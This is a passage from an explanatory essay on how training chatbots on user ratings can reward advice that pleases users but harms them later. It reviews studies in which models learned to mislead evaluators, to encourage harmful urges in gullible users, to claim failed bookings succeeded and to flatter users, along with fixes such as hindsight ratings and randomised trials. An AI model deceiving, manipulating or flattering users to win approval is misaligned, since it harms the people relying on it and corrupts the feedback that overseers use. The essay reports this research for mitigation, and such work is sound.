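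The developer could instead model the raters' beliefs and correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated rater. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect model of raters' beliefs isn't always enough, because two different sets of goals can lead to the same feedback. If users' ratings never depend on a particular consequence, no amount of rating data can show how much users would care about it.

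### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the problem on real people, using tasks with known right answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained a model for each task with RLHF. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

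They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' work before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew which version of the model it was judging.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
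|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first case, the evaluators' judgments ended up less accurate than random guessing.

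The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model often made up irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests, which its faulty programs often passed. The evaluators put in no less effort with the trained models, since the readers used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

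Nothing in the training was designed to produce deception. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the deception.

All the information needed to find the mistakes was available from the start, so the experiment didn't test delayed harm. That arguably makes the result more worrying, because the evaluators had the passage in front of them, while Suzy can't look up how a plan she hasn't yet followed will affect her Medicare premium. On the other hand, she could spend weeks on her decision or ask someone else, and the evaluators had only minutes. The models were also small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The experiment shows that approval and correctness can diverge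 under ordinary training, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in a current chatbot.

### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to that of an AI adviser. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

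In one setting, users asked for help with an urge, for example to take drugs or steal, and some of them gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed without users being able to see it. The chatbot learned to encourage the urges and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

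A third setting is closest to delayed harm. Users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup is unrealistic because every user who tried the harmful action enjoyed it. But it illustrates the danger of asking for a second rating too early, since a user who has smoked one cigarette has learned something about smoking but has not experienced lung disease.

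The researchers then made most users sensible. In the experiment with urges, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and give everyone else appropriate advice, which earned the most approval because it pleased both groups.

Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations should expect only two to involve a susceptible user, and has a 13% chance of finding none. With the same share of susceptible users, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

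Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- **Adding safety examples** to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer overconfident.
- **Removing conversations that another model judged harmful** often helped. In the booking experiment, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

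Williams and colleagues found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The study's main weakness is its simulated users, whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable. It shows what training can do if some real users behave this way, but not how many do. A developer would also normally combine user clicks with other rewards, as OpenAI did.

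### Approval in real conversations

The 2024 studies used small models, with hired evaluators or simulated users. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions published evidence from people using a commercial chatbot for their own purposes. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They looked for "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for each of these outcomes in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation is rated severe for distorted beliefs if the chatbot confirms a user's delusions, and severe for distorted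 actions if the user hands over many decisions to the chatbot.

Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would still mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe cases of at least one type in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

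The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three types, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

The ratings differed when users had apparently acted on what the chatbot said. Approval was well below average if the conversation contained signs that the user had taken an action or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude, then came back to say they regretted it. But approval stayed above average if the user had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, for example by confronting people they believed were conspiring against them. Most of these users still held the belief.

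The low ratings for distorted actions don't show how most people rate advice that has harmed them, or that users correct their ratings once they see the consequences. The researchers identified these cases partly by looking for regret, and people who write that they regret following advice are likely to press thumbs-down. The results for false beliefs are more informative because the researchers could identify those cases without any sign of regret. They suggest that acting on bad advice doesn't lower the rating if the user never realises that it was bad.

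Risky conversations may also get higher approval for reasons other than the risk itself. Some of them run to 50 or 100 exchanges, and people who talk to a chatbot for that long may like it more. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users who leave ratings may not be typical.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push Claude in this direction. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a reward model to choose the best from increasingly large groups. The procedure was the same as in the example with vague, sound and harmful answers, but this reward model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the groups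 grew.

This result is more encouraging than the approval figures alone, because combining several aims in a reward doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. However, this reward model didn't reduce the problem either. The test covered only artificial prompts and one reward model, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

### Whether users want to defer

Sharma and colleagues also suggest the ratings may be high because people want to hand over some decisions. Deferring isn't harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a tired person may be grateful for a clear instruction.

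One of the researchers' examples supports this. At one o'clock, a user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. One answer tells them to eat immediately, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers class the first answer as disempowering, but the reward model scored it higher. Many people would prefer it too, and it's hard to see why they would regret it later.

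In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, people who had discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship. Someone in that position could sincerely want the chatbot to agree with them, give it a thumbs-up and lose a friend, but wanting the advice doesn't mean they accepted that loss.

If people have good reasons to defer, they should still approve of the advice once they know how it turned out. If they only enjoyed the reassurance, their approval should fall, provided they recognise the harm. Testing which explanation is right requires later evidence, such as ratings given after people see simulated consequences, or a trial like one that followed users of sycophantic chatbots for three weeks.

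### What a transcript can show

The Anthropic study can't settle the question because it mostly measures the potential for harm. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't connect advice with a result the user described in a later conversation.

They did find signs within a single conversation that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of cases and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. But errors by the model that rated the conversations could also inflate the figures. The 0.048% is about a tenth of the share of conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. If the model wrongly saw signs of actual distortion in one in ten of those conversations, it would produce the same figure even if nobody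 had been misled.

The researchers checked the model's ratings of potential against human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale. One level separates mild from moderate, and the researchers used that boundary to decide which conversations counted as risky when they compared approval.

A transcript also can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message the chatbot wrote might have written something worse on their own.

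## Asking users again after the consequences

User ratings miss delayed harm partly because users give them before the harm appears, so the obvious remedy is to ask again later. A delayed rating, or hindsight rating, is a user's judgement of the same advice after seeing some of its consequences. A developer can get one by simulating the consequences or by waiting for the real ones.

### Foresight and hindsight

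*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an immediate rating is partly a forecast. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot before their television arrives can only guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

The method rests on a distinction between two values:

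foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a simulator predicts without reading the conversation

The conversation still affects what the user does, but it can't affect the simulator's prediction of how that action turns out.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. The three available cost $1,807, $1,475 and $953. The first two play 3D films, but the listing for the cheapest has no information about 3D. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three did, so the customer chose the $953 set. A chatbot trained with hindsight reported the information in the listings, and the customer chose the $1,475 set.

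Suppose a television is worth $2,000 to a shopper if it plays 3D films and $500 if it doesn't. If she believes the false claim that the cheapest set, at $953, plays them, she expects to gain $1,047 from buying it, compared with $525 from the $1,475 set. An immediate rating would therefore favour the false claim. If she then finds that the cheapest set doesn't play 3D films, she has lost $453, and a delayed rating would favour the honest answer.

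This works even if the simulator is uncertain whether the cheap set plays 3D films. If it estimates a 20% chance, the expected result is 0.2 × 1,047 − 0.8 × 453, a loss of about $153. Because the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't raise that 20% by sounding more confident, so training doesn't reward false optimism. But if the simulator wrongly put the chance above 65%, training would still favour the cheap set.

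Asking people to think ahead is not a substitute for asking them again after the consequences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had raters imagine someone following the advice consistently for a few months. That may well make them more careful, but they still have to predict the consequences themselves after reading the advice.

### Training on simulated consequences

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS, changes one step of ordinary RLHF. Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play both the customer and the simulator:

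1. The customer, who needs a particular feature, talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. In each store, the customer buys one of three items or nothing.
3. The simulator reveals the outcome, such as whether the item has the feature.
4. The customer says which store gave better service.

In the version with immediate ratings, the customer chooses between the stores without seeing any outcome. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons in each of three settings (shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses) and used them to train two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

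The researchers gave each purchase a "true utility" to measure whether the advice helped. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. A suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the $1,807 television would score 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and true utility of −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was still 0.12, so the simulator doesn't have to be more capable than the adviser, at least when the outcome is this simple.

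The hindsight training also helped somewhat outside shopping. It raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43.

These results depend on a simulated customer behaving like a real one. The researchers compared it with people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority every time, and 95% of its purchasing decisions matched. That is encouraging, but a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still have about a one in nine chance of agreeing in all ten scenarios.

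### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the version trained on immediate ratings and ten used the version trained with hindsight. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

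| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Delayed rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had all left the store without buying anything. A developer with only those ratings would still have thought the two chatbots about equally good. The second rating revealed the difference, because it fell by more than a point for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and hardly changed for the other.

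Immediate ratings were also more informative when the chatbot was more honest. They correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight version (p = 0.0005) but not for the other version (p = 0.47). If each p-value is based on the 100 people who used that version, the correlations were about 0.34 and 0.07 in size. Even with a correlation of 0.34, a person's rating only weakly predicts how well the chatbot served them.

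The p-values probably overstate how certain we should be about other shopping tasks. The chatbot's answers were written in advance, so people in the same scenario were judging much the same material. But the hindsight version consistently did better across the ten scenarios, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual product.

### What the simulator leaves out

The shopping study is good evidence that a second rating can reveal harm that the first did not. It is much weaker evidence about delayed harm, because the whole session, including the delay, took about five minutes. The purchases were hypothetical, and the buyers learned the one fact that mattered from a source they had no reason to doubt. Few people who follow medical or financial advice get such a clear answer. The chatbots also ran on small models from 2023 and 2024.

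Simulation can show users the consequences of advice without anyone having to wait or get hurt. A simulator could show Suzy her higher Medicare premium before she rates the advice, and show the man with bromism his three weeks in hospital. But it can show only the harms it represents. If it checked only whether his salt substitute was free of chloride, it would show a success, and his delayed rating would be as favourable as his immediate one. To detect the harm, it would have to predict that he would eat the bromide and model the effects on his body over several months.

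Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long chains of cause and effect. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not be rated lower for it.

### Waiting for real consequences

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, instead waited for something to happen in the user's life. Their Chrome extension, BITE, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation falls into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE shows a pop-up where the user rates the answer on qualities including accuracy, clarity and trustworthiness.

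BITE then monitors the user's Gmail account. If an email has the same topic as an earlier conversation and shares enough of its words, the tool shows the user the original exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. Someone who planned a trip with ChatGPT might get this question when a booking confirmation arrives. The user can also agree to share their browsing history from between the conversation and the email.

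Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users gave both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how many ratings changed.

| Quality | Rating rose | Rating fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

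Every quality moved in the unfavourable direction (a higher harmfulness rating is worse), and 32 of the 40 changes in trust were downward.

In interviews, participants described some of what changed their minds. One had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues before one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand it, and ended up with less food than expected, although BITE had not collected ratings for that conversation. Ratings could also rise, as when a participant who had asked about a school project raised the scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

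### How far to trust the BITE figures

If the five tests were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 23%. None of the five p-values was below .01, the threshold under the usual correction for multiple tests. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

The p-value of .068 for clarity also seems too high at first, because 29 independent ratings that all fell would give a p-value far below one in a million. The researchers don't report what they treated as one observation. But the standard approximation gives .068 for four observations that all fall, so they may have averaged each participant's ratings and found that four people's averages changed. That would sensibly avoid treating one person's ratings as independent. If they did this, the result for trust would be based on at most eight people.

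Ratings might fall for other reasons. Someone who starts with 5 out of 5 can only stay there or go down. The questions may also make people more critical, and one participant said the surveys had made them notice how often the chatbot agreed with them. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to ask some participants again at random times, with no email to prompt the question.

Ratings don't always fall with time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as slightly more competent over several sessions, while their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed about the same. They were rating the chatbot in general, not rating the same advice a second time, but the results count against assuming that people simply come to like chatbots less as they use them.

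Homework made up 69% of the conversations BITE recorded. A student may discover within two days that an answer was wrong, but not that getting the answer from a chatbot left them unprepared for next year's course. Very few conversations were about fitness, and none of the nine topics was medicine or personal finance, where delayed harm is a particular worry.

The email is also weak evidence of how things turned out. A hotel booking confirmation doesn't show whether the person enjoyed the stay. If the man with bromism had used BITE, the email most likely to trigger the second question would have been the receipt for his sodium bromide, which would have arrived before he became ill.

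BITE's rule for matching emails makes this worse. The rule divides the number of different words that appear in both the email and the conversation by the number that appear in either, and BITE asks the user again only if the result is above 0.5. If a conversation contains 200 different words, an email with 100 different words can't score above 0.5, even if all of them appear in the conversation. Short messages about real consequences, such as a bank's notice of a missed payment, would therefore often fail to trigger the question. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the email as only a proxy, and they suggest matching by meaning and using signals besides email.

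These are problems with a first version, and a larger study could fix many of them. Four others would remain even if thousands of people used the tool: the harm may arrive after the second question, or users may never notice it, blame it on something else or not report it. Waiting longer before asking again helps with the first of these but does little about the other three.

### Harm after the second question

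Forty-four hours after the man first took bromide, its level in his blood would have been only about an eighth of its eventual maximum. He would probably have felt fine and said the substitution was working. A second rating given that early can be worse than none, because it looks like evidence from experience.

Research on cancer treatment suggests that the timing of the question can also affect which advice looks better. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* cites a large prostate cancer study by Hurwitz and colleagues. The share of men who regretted their decision rose over time among those who had radiotherapy but fell among those who chose active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if necessary. An early survey would therefore have underestimated later regret about radiotherapy and overestimated later regret about surveillance. In another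 study the paper cites, however, regret stayed fairly stable among women with breast cancer.

A longer delay does fix this problem, as long as it is long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight can get as close as one likes to a judgement based on all the consequences. If a comparison of two pieces of advice covers only the first *N* steps after the conversation, the error is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

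Here *r* is the benefit in one step, and γ is how much a benefit counts compared with the same benefit one step earlier. Suppose each step is a month and γ is 0.99. Three months of hindsight could still miss 96% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. A year could miss 88%, and 20 years could miss 9%. These are worst cases, and most advice probably does much of its good or harm early. But the proof is reassuring only if the developer can wait until the harm appears, or simulate that far ahead.

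Two years might be long enough to wait before asking Suzy again about her Medicare premium, and the company could still use her answer to test whether newer versions of the chatbot give the same advice.

### Harm the user never notices

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. According to IBM Think's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, the developers had expected the tools to speed them up by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had sped them up, by 20%.

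These developers were using a tool rather than following advice, and the figure is out of date for current tools. METR (2026) thinks developers probably benefit more now, though it calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much. But the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still relevant to any delayed rating. They had finished the work and could already see the consequences, but they couldn't see how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they would have known no more about that a year later.

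The same thing happened in a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure of their own method. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so seeing how the purchase turned out would give the customer no reason to complain, even though they had paid $180 too much.

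This is a case of overtreatment. By the second rating, the customer could partly judge the dishwasher, which they couldn't do at first, but the chatbot's advice went wrong in the part that remained hidden. The researchers also tried revealing all the information at the end, which would expose the overpayment, but in real life someone first has to find out what the better alternative was.

False beliefs can also keep users from noticing harm. Sharma and colleagues found that some Claude users kept believing distorted claims after acting on them. If asked again, these users might just give another thumbs-up.

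### Harm blamed on something else

Sometimes people know that something has gone wrong but not why. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval strategy game. Each of the 26 players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own ship and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use in defence, and another how many to use in attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end.

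The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft out late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them all out immediately. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive strategy, and so kept following the more harmful advice. They delayed their attack instead, although its timing had less effect on the score.

The experiment doesn't show that delay caused this mistake. No comparison group got faster feedback, and players could see a running score throughout. Parakh and Feigh also inferred blame from how people played rather than asking them. Still, if people can't identify which of two advisers let them down in a seven-minute game, they seem unlikely to trace an illness to a conversation three months earlier.

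A longer delay would probably make this problem worse, because more possible causes arise in the meantime. Showing users the original conversation, as BITE does, should help more. If someone had shown the man with bromism his exchange about chloride when he fell ill, he or his doctors might have made the connection sooner. But BITE would need a trigger to show it to him then, and a hospital admission doesn't necessarily produce an email that resembles the conversation.

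People can also blame sound advice for bad luck. If a chatbot tells 10,000 people to invest in a broad mix of shares and the market crashes a week before they are asked the second question, thousands of them may rate the advice badly. Asking more people would average out individual luck, but not a crash that hit everyone. A developer who trained on those ratings would teach the chatbot to avoid recommending shares because of one crash.

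### Users who defend their choice or do not reply

A person who has moved their life savings on a chatbot's advice may not want to call the decision a mistake. None of these studies tests how much this reluctance affects delayed ratings. The shoppers in the hindsight study had little reason to defend their choices, since they had spent only a few minutes and none of their own money on a product they would never own. Their ratings may therefore have fallen more than those of people with more at stake would.

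Waiting could make people more candid, but it could also give them time to get used to the damage. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* surveyed 3,408 men roughly 15 years after they had their prostate removed, and 10.9% regretted the decision. Studies that followed patients for less than seven years have found regret in up to a quarter of them. The difference may arise because older men expect their health to decline or have adapted to lasting side effects, in which case less regret would not mean less harm. But the shorter studies covered different patients, and among the men in this survey, neither age nor time since surgery was associated with regret.

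One way to avoid this problem is to ask users what happened rather than whether the advice was good. Suzy might defend her decision to claim her pension early and still report accurately that her Medicare premium went up. Whether people keep or return a product provides similar evidence, although some may keep it to defend their purchase.

Users who don't reply are a bigger problem, because people who have been badly hurt may have stopped using the chatbot or be too ill to answer. A longer delay gives users more time to stop using it.

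In the BITE study, 111 of the 182 conversations lacked one or both ratings. Suppose users had reported harm from 7 of the 71 conversations with both. The true rate across all 182 could then be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the other 111 had caused harm, to about 65%, if all of them had. It would almost certainly be well inside that range, but the developer couldn't tell where from the ratings alone. To narrow the range, the developer would have to get more users to reply or find out in some other way what happened to those who didn't.

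## Following users over time with a comparison group

Asking users again doesn't show what would have happened without the advice, which is why the software developers in METR's study could misjudge whether AI had sped them up.

For one person, the effect of a piece of advice is:

effect = outcome with the advice − outcome without the advice

Nobody can observe both. But if researchers decide at random who gets the advice, the two groups start out alike apart from chance, and the researchers can estimate the average effect:

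average effect = average outcome of the advised group − average outcome of the comparison group

Suppose 1,000 retirees ask a chatbot when to claim their pensions and another 1,000 read a government booklet. Five years later, the chatbot group is receiving $300 a year less on average. The developer would learn from this that the chatbot did worse than the booklet, even if every user was satisfied and nobody had traced a loss to the chatbot. Suzy still couldn't tell whether she was one of the people who lost money.

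No trial of AI advice has come close to following people for five years. Most have lasted days or weeks, and their results depended a good deal on their design.

### What the comparison group receives

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, in eight groups whose chatbots had different instructions. A ninth group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

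Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. They were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Right after the conversation, they scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being, by 0.09. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the researchers found no lasting benefit or harm.

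People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher than people who ignored it, on a five-point scale of how much better it had made them feel, and their well-being improved more. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Without that comparison group, the advice would have looked like a success. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or those who act on suggestions were going to feel better anyway.

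The hobby group also limits what the trial can show, because its chatbot gave advice too, and 59.5% of the group reported following it. If talking to a chatbot about anything lifts or lowers people's mood, both groups got that effect and the comparison cancels it out. To measure it, the researchers would have needed a group that didn't talk to a chatbot. Two of the researchers list an affiliation with Limbic AI, a mental health AI company that could benefit from a finding that general-purpose chatbots don't help.

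A comparison group that gets nothing has the opposite weakness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app with an AI well-being coach, on 486 students at three American colleges. Half got the app for six weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. By the sixth week, the app group reported a third of a standard deviation more positive emotion than the waiting-list group and had improved more on loneliness, belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and general flourishing declined in the waiting-list group but held steady in the app group. The groups didn't differ significantly on depression, anxiety or stress.

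If these benefits hold up, they count against assuming that weeks of AI advice must do damage. But the students knew whether they had been given a well-being app, and they rated their own well-being. As Cachia and colleagues acknowledge, some of the improvement could come from students feeling supported or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The statistical evidence is also weaker than six independent positive results would be, because the outcomes overlap and all six p-values for change over time lie between .02 and .05.

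Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author advises it and holds shares. The other authors, who declared no conflicts, ran recruitment and data collection. The team published its data and analysis code.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most directly relevant to user ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering or had done something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy agreement could do harm.

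All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to support the user's views. For the neutral one, a second step removed any validating language from each answer before the user saw it. A difference between the users of these two chatbots therefore comes from the sycophantic chatbot's agreement with its users rather than from using AI.

After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversation more helpful than users of the neutral one did. They also felt better and more understood, and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. A developer who ran an A/B test for the full three weeks and looked only at these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version.

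But the same people were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (adjusted p = .022). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

The satisfaction result needs some caution because the researchers had registered it in advance only as an exploratory measure, and they tested enough outcomes that one could differ between groups by chance. Their four primary outcomes were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, rating oneself above others, and preferring AI to people for advice. Of these, only the preference for AI differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Time spent with others and emotional well-being did not differ significantly either.

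The true effect may also be smaller than 0.20. With about 341 people per group, an observed difference has to be at least 0.15 to reach the usual threshold of significance. If the true effect were 0.10, a trial this size would usually miss it, and any estimate that did detect it would be too large.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. Users in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Alternatively, the chatbot may have turned users against whoever they had fallen out with. The researchers tested this on 1,099 other people and found no increase in blame after one conversation, though 12 conversations might do more.

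If the result holds, it is a mild case of delayed harm, and session ratings pointed in the wrong direction. The harm is mild because 5.51 is still well above the middle of the scale and people saw their friends as much as before. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow over a year or fade once people stopped using the chatbot. Letting users choose their chatbot wouldn't prevent it, since 54.6% of people in a separate experiment preferred the sycophantic one after trying all three. They were no more likely than the others to say they chose their chatbot for its useful advice.

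### How long to keep watching

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial for four weeks. Their 2,028 British participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to set how strongly it behaved like someone seeking a friendship, using five settings from cold and formal to very warm.

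In the first conversation, users rated the friendship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. The gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth, so a developer who tested only the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal almost threefold. Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Users of the friendship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, but they did not find the chatbot any more helpful.

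A month of this made no detectable difference to emotional health. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which is fairly strong evidence against any sizeable effect over four weeks.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder about leaving it. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. Roughly one more person fitted it for every 23 given a friendship-seeking version instead of a formal one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics. The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", but the pattern is a warning sign of dependence rather than a harm in itself.

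People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group did about as well as the single-conversation group, while the politics group did better. This suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to have one conversation or a month of them. The published figures also look wrong, because the politics group's benefit of 0.09 standard deviations is almost at the bottom of its interval, 0.08 to 0.25.

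*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, was shorter still. Each day for five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that knew nothing about them, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had their answers to a long questionnaire. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted, or how much they regretted what they had told it. The result for regret is hardly surprising, since few disclosures would have had any consequences by day five.

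In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The chatbots may have caused this, but every group used one. A fourth group with no chatbot would have shown whether five days of questions about relationships alone could produce the change.

### Practice scores and exam scores

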